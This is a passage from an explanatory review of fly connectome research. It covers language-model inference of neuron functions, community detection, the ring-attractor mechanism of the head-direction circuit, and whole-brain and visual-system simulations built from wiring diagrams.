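Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, tried to infer a function for every cell type in the adult fly's brain. They first used a language model to extract known functions from the 1,966 published papers their software could download, which gave them functions for 411 types. They took others from lists compiled by experts.

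For each of about 9,000 types, they then gave the model a summary of the type's strong connections, the likely sign of each, and the known functions of types upstream and downstream, but withheld the type's own function. The model returned a proposed function, the situations in which it would apply and the connections that supported it.

For 488 types with known functions, Yin and Cardona converted the proposed and published descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Descriptions of the same type were more similar than descriptions of different types, but the median difference in similarity was only 0.088 on a scale where identical lists score 1. Two descriptions could also be similar because both concern vision, even if they describe different functions. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they did not systematically check for this.

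They checked whether the model was merely recalling papers from its training. Replacing every type's name with a dummy name changed the scores only slightly. When they kept the name of the type in question but removed the known functions and disguised the other names, 77% of the scores fell. The model was therefore using the information it was given, although it might still recognise a famous circuit from the functions of its neurons. A useful comparison would be to assign each type the known function of its strongest partner and see how much better the model does.

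The best test is a neuron called LoVPN. Yin and Cardona generated their proposal about LoVPN on 20 June 2026, the day before Coban, Harris and colleagues released an experimental study of the neuron. The proposal was that LoVPN, a visual neuron, responds strongly only when input from other senses is weak, and that a type called LHPV6m1 is one source of its inhibition. In the experiments, removing the fly's antennae increased LoVPN's response to light, and silencing LHPV6m1 improved visual learning.

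This is an impressive match, and LoVPN was the only suitable case they found, so they could not have picked the best of many. But it is a single success, and these results do not test the proposal's claims about memory and exploration. Checking a random sample of types, including failures, would show how far to trust the other 9,000. The method relies on types to link results from many living flies to one map, but it does not require communities.

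### What communities add

A list of types does not show which types work together. Perceiving motion takes photoreceptors, several intermediate types and motion detectors, which differ in both shape and partners. Communities could identify these groups, particularly if researchers first merge the repeated copies of each type. In the nine-neuron example, merging the columns leaves a single chain from E to F to G, so any community with more than one type must combine different parts of the circuit.

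Matsliah and colleagues similarly clustered their 227 types by how similar their partners were. They used the well-studied types in each cluster to guess what the rest do, and proposed subsystems for motion, objects and colour. The six types in Seung's circuit also form a cluster. The object subsystem has 51 types, but physiologists had found small-object detection in only two of them, T2 and T3. Matsliah and colleagues present the others' functions as hypotheses.

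These clusters are based on similar partners, but when strongly connected types were drawn close together, members of the same cluster also tended to end up close together. In the larva, many of Winding and colleagues' types also have strong connections among their own members. Types and communities can therefore overlap a good deal when a circuit is not repeated, or when the copies of a repeated circuit have been merged.

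Assigning each type to one subsystem can still mislead. For example, Mi4 falls in the colour subsystem, but it has strong partners in both the colour and object subsystems and sends its strongest output to a type in the brightness pathway. Earlier researchers had assigned it to motion. Matsliah and colleagues call Mi4 a hub and recognise that a type can have several functions.

Block models can find either cell types or communities. Suppose one fits three blocks to the nine-neuron graph, ignoring synapse counts. With the simple code from earlier, locating the six connections takes 11.7 bits if the blocks are columns and 12.8 if they are types, so the columns fit slightly better. If every E cell instead connected to all three F cells, and every F cell to all three G cells, locating the connections would take no further bits with types and 42.7 with columns. Which grouping fits better therefore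 depends on how far connections spread between columns.

### Where type boundaries are uncertain

Some neurons vary gradually, so there is no obvious place to divide them into types. If a proposed split would put one type in the upper half of the visual field and another in the lower half, Matsliah and colleagues reject it and treat the cells as one type whose connections vary with position. This rule makes sense for a system that repeats the same calculation across the image, but it could hide a real difference between cells that receive input from the sky and cells that receive input from the ground.

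Cell type boundaries in the central complex changed when Schlegel and colleagues retyped 897 neurons there using three hemispheres. They obtained 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. A third of the new types recombined neurons from several old ones, so merging the old types would not have produced them.

Cell numbers can also vary between flies. FlyWire's fly has about 2,590 Kenyon cells per side, compared with 1,917 in the hemibrain, and has nearly twice as many cells of one Kenyon cell type. This makes it harder to apply a rule that each type should contain similar numbers of cells from each hemisphere.

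Different kinds of evidence can also suggest different groupings. Neurons with similar connections may use different transmitters or descend from different stem cells, and Schlegel and colleagues would not put them in one type. Neurons that differ in wiring can also have similar gene expression. The eight types of T4 and T5 motion detector look like a single type by gene expression in the adult fly, although they differ earlier in development. Merging them would combine cells that respond to motion in different directions.

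## How the fly's head-direction circuit was explained

A small circuit near the centre of the fly's brain keeps track of which way the fly is facing. It is probably the clearest case in which a connectome has helped to establish a mechanism, the strongest of the four senses of explanation set out at the start. But theorists had proposed the mechanism in the 1990s, and physiologists had recorded most of the activity it predicts by 2017. A map of the circuit's synapses followed in 2020.

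### Ring-attractor theory

Mammals have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the head points in a particular direction. These cells keep signalling direction in darkness and update the signal as the animal turns. Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, trace the usual explanation to Skaggs and colleagues (1995) and Zhang (1996), who proposed a type of network now called a ring attractor. Its neurons form a ring, ordered by preferred direction. Each neuron excites those with similar preferred directions and inhibits those with different ones. This leaves a single bump of activity, whose position on the ring represents the head's direction.

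Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write a ring attractor with N neurons as

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] r_k + c

Here h_j is the total input to neuron j, and θ_j is its preferred direction. The activity r_k of neuron k equals its input when that input is positive and is zero otherwise. J_E sets the strength of the local excitation, J_I is a negative number that adds the same inhibition between all neurons, and c is a constant input to every neuron. Finally, v is the animal's turning speed, and τ sets how quickly the neurons respond.

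Suppose there are six neurons, with J_E = 4, J_I = −1, c = 2 and no turning. Each neuron then excites itself with a strength of 1/2 and its two neighbours with a strength of 1/6. It inhibits the next two with a strength of 1/2 and the one opposite with a strength of 5/6. All three of these patterns of activity persist:

| Bump centred at | 0° neuron | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
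| 0° | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 11° | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 30° | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the 0° neuron receives 6/2 from itself, 3/6 from each neighbour and 2 from outside, which adds up to 6, its current activity. The 120° neuron receives 3/6 − 6/2 − 3 × 5/6 + 2 = −3, so it stays silent. The outside input is the same for every neuron, so the network stores the direction only in the position of the bump.

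When the animal turns, the sine term makes each active neuron excite its neighbour on one side and inhibit its neighbour on the other. With v = 0.1, the 60° neuron in the first row gains about 0.13 units per time constant τ, and the 300° neuron loses the same amount. After about eight time constants, the activity is close to the second row. If the turn ends there, the bump stays at 11°. A brain could produce this shift with two extra rings of neurons, one for each direction of turn, that copy the bump and send it back with an offset.

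### Finding the bump in a fly

Seelig and Jayaraman found such a bump in the fly in 2015. They recorded from EPG neurons, whose branches divide a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body into wedges, so the ring in the theory corresponds to a physical ring in the brain. The fly walked on a floating ball with its head fixed under a microscope, and the ball's movements rotated the visual scene around the fly. A single bump of calcium activity moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. The bump also tracked turns in darkness, though less accurately, and could stay in place for several seconds while the fly stood still.

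The bump's width hardly depended on the scene. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* gives the measured widths as about 82° when the fly saw a single bar and 85° when it saw a panorama. This fits a ring attractor, in which the connections largely determine the bump's shape. But EPG neurons could have copied the bump from other cells, so recordings alone could not show that these neurons helped create it.

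Kim and colleagues therefore used a laser in 2017 to create a bump at a new position. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that the new bump could replace the existing one, as it should if distant parts of the ring suppress each other. The experiment also tested whether inhibition gets stronger with distance. In the six-neuron example, opposite neurons inhibit each other most strongly, so replacing a bump on the opposite side should take more laser power than replacing a closer one. In the fly, the same power was enough whether the bumps were 90° or 180° apart, which suggests that the inhibition is roughly uniform.

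That year, Green and colleagues and Turner-Evans and colleagues independently identified the PEN neurons as the ones that move the bump. Turner-Evans and colleagues (2017) combined calcium imaging with electrical recordings from single cells in walking flies. They located the bump by drawing an arrow towards each sector of the ring, with longer arrows for more active sectors, and adding the arrows together. The activity of PEN neurons depends on both the fly's heading and its turning speed. Artificially stimulating a subset of them shifts the bump predictably, according to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*.

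The 2017 work also produced a model in which EPG and PEN neurons excite each other in loops. Given realistic turning speeds, the model tracked heading accurately in the dark. However, the researchers had to choose connection strengths that made it work, because nobody had measured the synapses.

Light microscopy had already narrowed the possibilities. The protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure next to the ellipsoid body, has about 18 classes of neurons, and *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* notes that only three connect the two structures reciprocally. But modellers usually assumed that neurons with overlapping branches formed synapses, as in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman's *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2018), the fly stimulation study mentioned earlier, provided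 causal evidence but could not firmly establish which connections were direct.

### The circuit by cell type

To find the direct connections, Turner-Evans and colleagues traced selected neurons by hand in images of the brain that FlyWire later mapped in full. In the ellipsoid body and bridge, they identified the sending cell for about 60% of these neurons' input synapses. They also measured which genes each cell type uses, to work out its transmitter and the receptors on its targets. They then silenced some types with a mutation that blocks synaptic transmission when the brain is warmed to 30 °C, and observed the effect on the bump.

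Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues then used the hemibrain map to analyse all roughly 3,000 neurons in the central complex, the navigation region that contains both structures (*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, 2021).

| Cell type | Effect on its targets | Part in the circuit | Result of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Excites | Holds the bump | Blocking its output destroyed the bump |
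| PEN1 | Excites | Returns EPG signals to the ring with an offset | Stimulating it moves the bump |
| PEG and PEN2 | Excite | Return EPG signals through a longer loop | Silencing PEN2 nearly abolished the bump in the dark |
| Δ7 | Inhibits EPG; its effect on PEN2 is uncertain | Suppresses activity away from the bump | Blocking its output left one bump, which moved erratically |
| Visual ring neurons | Inhibit | Tie the bump to what the fly sees | Silencing their visual input made tracking as poor as in darkness |

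EPG neurons within a wedge excite each other, as the theory requires. When Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the neurons' output, the bump disappeared, and activity rose across the whole ellipsoid body whenever the fly turned. EPG neurons therefore help generate the bump rather than just receiving it from elsewhere.

PEN1 neurons closely match the theory's offset connections. They receive input directly from EPG neurons in the bridge and send output to EPG neurons about 45° further round the ring. PEN1 neurons from the left half of the bridge shift the bump clockwise, and those from the right half shift it anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one side becomes more active than the other, which pushes the bump round. Turner-Evans and colleagues also found synapses from EPG back onto PEN neurons within the ellipsoid body, which nobody had predicted. These synapses may help the bump persist while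 the fly stands still.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* traces part of the turning signal back to the nerve cord. Two descending neurons that influence wing steering also connect to an ascending neuron, which can excite the cells that signal turning speed to PEN1. Based on this wiring, the researchers suggest that the compass may use this copy of the steering command to anticipate a turn, but a recording is still needed to test the idea.

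The connectome showed that another type, PEG, connects to PEN2 neurons, which excite EPG neurons. Modellers had assumed that PEG excited EPG directly. In darkness, silencing PEN2 almost abolished the bump. When the fly could see a stripe, the bump returned and tracked its movements, so visual input can compensate for the missing loop.

Inhibition in this circuit is more complicated than most models assumed. Δ7 neurons receive input from EPG neurons over much of the bridge and send output mainly to EPG neurons that prefer distant directions. Their activity peaks 180° from the EPG bump, as expected if they suppress competing bumps. Blocking their output left a single bump of normal width, whereas losing the main source of inhibition should have changed the bump's shape or allowed several bumps to form. The bump no longer followed the fly's turns reliably, so Δ7 neurons stabilise its movement,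 but other cells must help to keep it single.

Δ7 neurons release glutamate, which FlyWire's analysts treat as inhibitory, and stimulation experiments confirm that Δ7 neurons inhibit EPG neurons. But PEN2 activity in the bridge rises and falls with Δ7 activity, so Turner-Evans and colleagues suspect that Δ7 excites PEN2. If they are right, a connection's sign cannot always be inferred from its transmitter, and treating glutamate as always inhibitory would mislabel this connection.

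### What synapse counts left out

Ring neurons, which respond to visual features and inhibit EPG neurons, show another limit of synapse counts. In models of the compass, a ring neuron inhibits most of the EPG ring but spares one region, so the bump settles there when the fly sees a particular feature. Turner-Evans and colleagues expected to find fewer synapses at the spared position, but the counts were nearly constant in the part of the ring they traced.

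Their recordings still gave indirect evidence for uneven inhibition. When a stripe appeared, total EPG activity normally rose. After they blocked EPG output, which removed the bump, the stripe made total activity fall. This fits a pattern in which inhibition increases over most of the ring but decreases at the bump. The missing pattern may be in the strengths of the synapses, which experience could change without changing the number of synapses. If so, the wiring diagram shows the compass's parts but not how the compass is currently aligned with the surroundings.

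Hulse and colleagues also found connections between ring neurons that the theory had not predicted. In nearly every type of ring neuron, the neurons form synapses with others of the same type. The types also inhibit each other in a rough hierarchy, with ER4m, a type that responds to polarised light, at the top of one group. This arrangement could help the fly choose between conflicting cues, such as the sun's position and the polarisation of the sky. Researchers could test this idea by showing a fly two conflicting cues and silencing ER4m.

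Overall, the measured connections resembled those in the 2017 model. This is good evidence for the model, since the researchers had chosen its connection strengths without data on the synapses. However, Turner-Evans and colleagues had traced only part of the ring and filled in the rest by assuming that the pattern repeated.

The silencing experiments also connect the circuit to behaviour. Normally, each fly keeps the stripe at its own preferred angle, which varies widely between flies. When Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the output of EPG neurons, Δ7 neurons or the cells that supply the ring neurons with visual signals, the flies all walked towards the stripe. They could still see it, but could no longer keep an arbitrary heading relative to it.

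### Accuracy with few neurons

The fly has fewer than 50 EPG neurons, grouped into about eight units 45° apart. Classical ring attractors need many neurons to hold a bump of activity at any angle. In a small one, the bump usually drifts to a few favoured directions and fails to follow slow turns.

Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in flies walking in darkness. They compared the bump's position when a fly stopped with its position when the fly started walking again, and found no sign of drift towards favoured directions. In several flies, the bump also followed slow turns smoothly.

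They then proved that a small network can avoid the faults if the strength of its excitation, J_E, is exactly right. A network of N neurons has N − 3 suitable values of J_E, and in their model four neurons are enough. With six neurons the values are 12, 4 and 2.4, which is why the earlier example uses 4. If J_E were 3, the bump in the second row would slide back towards 0°, losing about two-thirds of its displacement in four time constants.

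Small networks can be precise, but they are more sensitive than large ones to noise and poor tuning. For a given suitable value of J_E, doubling the number of neurons doubles the margin for error. Noorman and colleagues do not know whether the fly tunes its connections this finely. The synapses between EPG neurons might allow such tuning, but the neurons' own electrical properties, which a wiring diagram does not include, could also hold the bump in place.

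### From heading to steering

To navigate toward a goal, the fly must compare its heading with the goal's direction. Several research groups predicted that PFL3 neurons make this comparison, partly because of another offset in the wiring. According to *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, these neurons receive two copies of the heading signal, one in each half of the brain, shifted by about 90° in opposite directions. They can compare each copy with a bump of activity that represents the goal.

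In a simplified version, each population's activity depends on the cosine of the angle between the goal and its shifted heading. If the goal is e degrees to one side, the two cosines are cos(e − 90°) = sin e and cos(e + 90°) = −sin e, so their difference is 2 sin e. The difference is zero when the fly faces its goal, 1 when the goal is 30° to one side and −1 when it is 30° to the other. PFL3 neurons connect to descending neurons that drive turning, so the sign of the difference can determine which way the fly turns.

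Two studies in 2024 provided the experimental evidence. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues characterised a circuit that compares the fly's heading and goal angles to produce a steering signal. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* reports that the left and right PFL3 populations represent the two shifted copies and that the earlier predictions were largely correct.

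This is a stronger test than most of the community-based predictions described earlier, because researchers predicted what particular cells would do before experiments confirmed it. The recordings also revealed an unexpected role for PFL2 neurons, which appear to help the fly correct large errors quickly without overshooting when it is nearly on course.

The comparison for flight may involve a different cell type, PFL1. In the BANC connectome, PFL1's targets probably include descending neurons for flight steering, which researchers could not fully identify from earlier maps. This extends the PFL3 account to another behaviour, but the evidence so far is only anatomical.

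### What community detection contributed

One of BANC's 13 networks consists largely of the central complex, so clustering can find the region that contains the compass. But anatomists already knew that region's boundary. *The Topographical Mapping in Drosophila Central Complex Network and Its Signal Routing* notes that a sheath of glia, the brain's supporting cells, separates the central complex from its surroundings. The studies that established the compass's mechanism started from known cell types and did not use communities.

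Dividing the region further would not have revealed the mechanism either. The excitatory links between neighbours in the six-neuron example form a ring with six equal edges. Five divisions of this ring, two into pairs and three into halves, reach the highest possible Q of 0.167. None is meaningful, because a ring attractor works only if the bump can pass smoothly across every boundary.

Coarse communities can also separate parts that work together. Kunin and colleagues divided the hemibrain into eight communities, placing the ellipsoid body, which represents the fly's heading, in a different community from the fan-shaped body, where PFL3 neurons compare the heading with the goal. This division is anatomically reasonable, but the steering circuit spans both communities.

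The explanation needs each cell's type, its position on the ring, and the sign of its connections. A table of connections between types would show that EPG and PEN1 cells excite each other, but it would omit the 45° offset. Without that offset, the loop could strengthen the bump but not move it.

The best argument for finding the network's boundary is that it helps researchers decide where they can reasonably study a circuit by itself. The central-complex network receives weak input from BANC's other networks, which makes it more plausible that the region's own connections sustain the bump and that a model can leave out most of the brain. Turner-Evans and colleagues needed a simplification like this because they traced only selected neurons in a circuit that, they warned, is not isolated.

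A boundary would be even more useful in an unfamiliar brain that has no glial sheath and has not been studied by anatomists for a century. Clustering could narrow the search from about 160,000 neurons to a few thousand, which researchers could then sort into types and check for repeated connections with an offset. However, they could not predict from the boundary what kind of circuit they would find inside. BANC's olfactory networks are similarly set apart, but the mushroom body inside them is not known to work as a ring attractor.

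### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree mainly about where the inhibition comes from. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares two families of connectome-based models, one with inhibition from ring neurons and the other with inhibition from Δ7 neurons. The laser experiment suggested uniform inhibition, which ring neurons could provide. But Hulse and colleagues infer from the wiring that Δ7 neurons shape the signal into a smooth wave before it leaves the bridge. Both accounts may be right, since the two types of neuron act in different places.

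It is also unclear whether the compass represents the direction of the head or of the body. Hulse and colleagues call it a head-direction signal because the sensory cues reach it in head-centred coordinates, but when they wrote, nobody had recorded it in a fly that could move its head freely. The lack of such recordings also makes it hard to know how accurate the compass is during natural behaviour.

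Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024) question how far the wiring determines the mechanism. In *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, they argue that existing models are too simple to be compatible with the connectome. They build new models from the measured synapse counts among EPG and Δ7 neurons. They convert these counts into connection strengths using four adjustable multipliers, one for each kind of connection within and between the two types.

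They find three kinds of network that all reproduce the recorded EPG activity. In some, all the inhibitory neurons are active, while in others some fall silent, which changes the routes by which EPG neurons affect each other. So more than one detailed mechanism remains possible even when the wiring and the bump are known. The pattern of inhibitory activity differs among the three kinds, so precise recordings from individual Δ7 cells could distinguish them.

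## What must be added to a wiring diagram to predict behaviour

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the muscles of a crab's stomach, has one of the best-known wiring diagrams in neuroscience. It produces a fast rhythm that filters food and a slower one that works the teeth inside the stomach. Neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond to their inputs, can start, stop, speed up or reshape these rhythms, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other, all without new connections.

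Two neurons that inhibit each other can behave in different ways without any change in wiring. If their firing does not weaken over time, whichever fires first keeps the other silent. But if a neuromodulator makes each neuron's firing weaken over time, the silent one eventually starts firing and silences the first. It then weakens in turn, so the pair alternates. The speed of the rhythm depends on how quickly they weaken, which the wiring diagram does not show.

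Circuits with the same wiring but different cell properties can also produce the same rhythm, as Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). In the earlier four-neuron example, if we ignore the weak link from C to B, D receives 108 through B and 56 through C, for a total of 164. If B responds about half as strongly to its input and C twice as strongly, D receives 52 through B and 112 through C, which is still 164. Recording D alone could not distinguish the two circuits, but silencing B would, because D would then receive 56 in the first circuit and 112 in the second.

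*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) analyses rhythm-generating circuits in which the wiring is fixed and only the neurons' own properties can change. Neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same change because their underlying properties differ, which makes the effects of an intervention hard to predict.

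Modellers therefore have to add information, and even quite general information can help. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, required only that a model of cortex neither fall silent nor become unstable, and this was enough to give realistic activity in its layers and areas. For the two strongest results from the fly, modellers assumed in one case that all neurons work alike, and in the other trained the model on a task.

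### A whole fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, the voltage v and the incoming drive g follow

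dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20 and dg/dt = −g/5

In this model, a neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. Each incoming spike raises g by 0.275 mV per synapse if the sender is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. Because the voltage v lags behind g, one excitatory spike through n synapses raises v by at most about 0.043n mV. A single spike would need about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons fire only when many spikes arrive close together. Unlike BANC's influence score, the model includes both thresholds and inhibition.

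Apart from the wiring, the predicted transmitters and the 0.275 mV, the numbers come from earlier fly experiments and models. Shiu and colleagues chose the 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because the model was tuned to make sugar activate MN9, that result is not a test of the model, but the model's predictions about other neurons are.

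To make those predictions, they switched on taste neurons in the simulation and recorded which other neurons responded. They then activated or silenced the responding neurons one at a time and observed the effect on MN9. They compared the results with experiments on living flies, some done earlier and others new:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of ten cell types known to respond to sugar do so in the model? | All ten |
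| Which of these ten, all able to trigger feeding movements, activate MN9 in the model? | Eight |
| Which of 106 cell types lift the proboscis segment when activated? | Ten of the 11 predicted types did, and so did four of the 95 others |
| Which neurons are needed for the response to water? | Five of the six predicted neurons were, and so was one of five others |

Of 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. This figure slightly overstates how good the model is, because most of the 106 cell types screened do not move the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model also found ten of the 14 active types with only one false alarm, which is much more impressive. Excluding this screen, its accuracy is 84%.

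The best evidence comes from predictions that were not obvious beforehand. Researchers had thought that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, but not enough to stop its response to strong sugar. Experiments in flies confirmed both predictions.

Antennal grooming provided a second case. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Only the first group strongly activated aBN1, both in the model and in recordings from flies, although one might expect both groups to activate it from the synapse counts. Based on the model, three inhibitory neurons may cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this by silencing them in a fly.

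The model leaves out spontaneous firing, so inhibiting a neuron that has no input does nothing. This may explain why activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, moves the proboscis in a real fly but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and silencing that neuron could remove inhibition from the motor pathway.

Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron. Shiu and colleagues conclude that their approach will work poorly where neuropeptides or constant background inhibition are important. The model also leaves out gap junctions, neuron shape and internal states such as hunger.

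The predictions depended more on the signs of connections than on their exact strength. Accuracy stayed at 85% or more when Shiu and colleagues changed the strength of every synapse by 30% or the strength of inhibition by 50%. But when they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. As the fly's compass shows, glutamate may not have the same effect everywhere, so such errors could matter in other circuits.

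### A visual system trained to detect motion

Assuming that all neurons are identical works poorly for detecting motion, which requires comparing signals that arrive with different delays. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the properties of neurons vary between cell types and trained their model to find suitable values. They joined detailed maps of small parts of the optic lobe and repeated the pattern across 721 columns, producing a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types.

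The voltage V of neuron i follows

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α σ N_ij f(V_j) + V_rest + e_i

where N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j, σ is the connection's sign, and e_i is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive. The function f is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The wiring fixes N_ij, and σ comes mainly from data on which genes each type uses. Training sets the time constant τ and resting voltage V_rest for each type, and the strength of one synapse, α, for each pair of connected types.

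Their calculation of how many values a model must learn shows how much each kind of knowledge helps:

| Assumption added | Values left to learn |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of one type share properties and a repeating pattern of connections | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the wiring exist | 55,185 |
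| Strength is proportional to synapse count for each pair of types | 734 |

Cell types give the largest reduction, because one set of values can serve hundreds of copies of the same neuron.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network without recordings from neurons, using clips from an animated film for which they knew how each part of the picture moved. A small decoder turned the simulated neurons' activity into an estimate of that motion. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion itself and the simulated neurons had to do so.

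They trained 50 models and compared the ten best at the task with results from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening, the median prediction of the ten models was correct. The best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that their main input neurons are insensitive to its direction. The models suggested that five TmY types might respond to motion too, which new recordings could test.

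Lappalainen and colleagues then removed some of the information to see what mattered. Models with the measured wiring and signs but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but not sensitivity to direction. Models that had to learn the synapse counts during training still identified direction-sensitive neurons, but got their preferred directions wrong. Models predicted activity poorly if they were given only which cell types connect and had to learn which individual cells connect, or if they gave all excitatory types one set of properties and all inhibitory types another.

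### How recordings can remove the remaining ambiguity

Even with the wiring, synapse signs, cell types and task specified, the 50 models did not all reach the same solution. T4c, one of the T4 motion detectors, responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. These three groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct group did best, but its error was only 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

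Recordings could separate these solutions much more clearly, and recording one cell type also gives information about types that nobody recorded. In the models that gave T4c the wrong preferred direction, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4, had reversed preferences for light and dark. Keeping only the models that matched T4c's known direction was enough to correct Mi4 and Mi9 too.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* provides a more general theory of this problem. In this 2025 paper, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar use an artificial "teacher" network in place of the brain. They train a "student" network, which has the same connections but starts with different cell and synapse properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. They find that a connectome often doesn't determine the activity, even when the network has to perform a particular task. Recordings from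 a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

The four-neuron example shows why. If we know the wiring and record only D, we have one equation, 108b + 56c = 164, where b and c are the unknown strengths of B's and C's responses. Infinitely many pairs of values fit. If we also record B, we know b, and the equation gives c, so we can predict C's activity without recording it.

In a larger network, the number of recordings needed depends on how many independent ways the unknown properties could change the activity, so no single number or percentage applies to every brain. If the activity of 1,000 neurons can differ from the model's prediction in only 20 independent ways, 20 well-chosen recordings could be enough in a noise-free linear network, but not if all 20 neurons carry the same signal.

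This method still needs the connectome. Without it, a model fitted to some of the neurons fails to predict the rest, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar report in a related conference abstract, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). Their theory can also help experimenters choose which neurons to record. But the teacher and student follow the same kind of equations, whereas a real brain has signals that the model leaves out, such as the neuropeptides that the worm uses widely. These signals could cause errors that more recordings of the same kind would not remove.

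Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also reduces the ambiguity. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained new networks with the same connections but unknown strengths. The typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Good estimates of synaptic strength might therefore replace some recordings, particularly in densely connected circuits.

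### Later simulations of the fly's visual system

Several newer studies extend these models, with less experimental support. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Shiu and colleagues' type of model to 138,639 neurons. They simulated a dark bar at various angles by activating L1, L2 and L3 cells, which receive signals from the photoreceptors, and measured which neurons responded most strongly to which angle.

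In the simulation, the Dm3 and TmY types that Seung had identified from their inputs were sensitive to the bar's angle. The three Dm3 types preferred angles of about 0°, 60° and 120°. Across the neurons tested, the simulated preference differed from the angle suggested by the layout of each cell's inputs by an average of 13.7°, compared with 45° expected for random angles.

This agreement mainly shows that the rest of the simulated brain does not override the effect of a neuron's direct inputs. It does not independently confirm Seung's predictions, because both methods use the wiring. The simulation also failed an important check. Most T4 and T5 cells hardly fired, although experiments have shown that they respond to orientation as well as motion. Liew and colleagues suggest that their stationary bars may have been too weak a stimulus. The simulated neurons' identical timing could be another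 reason, because the trained models relied heavily on differences between cell types.

Liew and colleagues also claim that neurons with similar preferences cluster together and form maps like those in the visual cortex of cats, including "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle rotates. The evidence for clustering is better than the evidence for pinwheels, because they averaged the preferences of nearby neurons before drawing the map, and averaging randomly scattered angles can also produce pinwheels.

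The original map excluded Dm3 and Dm15, which each prefer a single angle, even though Dm3 cells made up 1,245 of the 1,710 angle-sensitive neurons in that layer. According to an erratum, including them adds a band, but the map remains visible. Nobody has tested the maps in living flies.

In *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) add up the routes from the early visual cells to every other neuron, rather than simulating individual spikes. This gives each neuron a map of how light at different points should affect it. Their preprint reports an average correlation of 0.84 with 22 sets of recorded responses, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model. This would be a large improvement, but they also smoothed and reshaped the output to resemble biological activity. Giving the earlier model the same treatment would show how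 much of the gain comes from their use of the wiring.

Whether a model identifies a unique circuit for a behaviour can depend on how much error the researcher accepts, even when the wiring and all the cell properties are known. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce the behaviour of an existing connectome-based model. With an error tolerance of 0.05, the search found only one set that was good enough. With a tolerance of 0.10, at least three different sets worked, each with 148 or 149 neurons.

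### Simulated bodies and "uploaded" flies

Xie and colleagues also connected their visual model to a simulated fly body. They replaced an artificial vision network with the model's predicted responses for 16 types of visual neuron that carry signals from the optic lobe to the central brain. After training by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error, the simulated fly could fly along a trench and avoid obstacles. Blocking some of the neuron types made it stray off course or crash more often.

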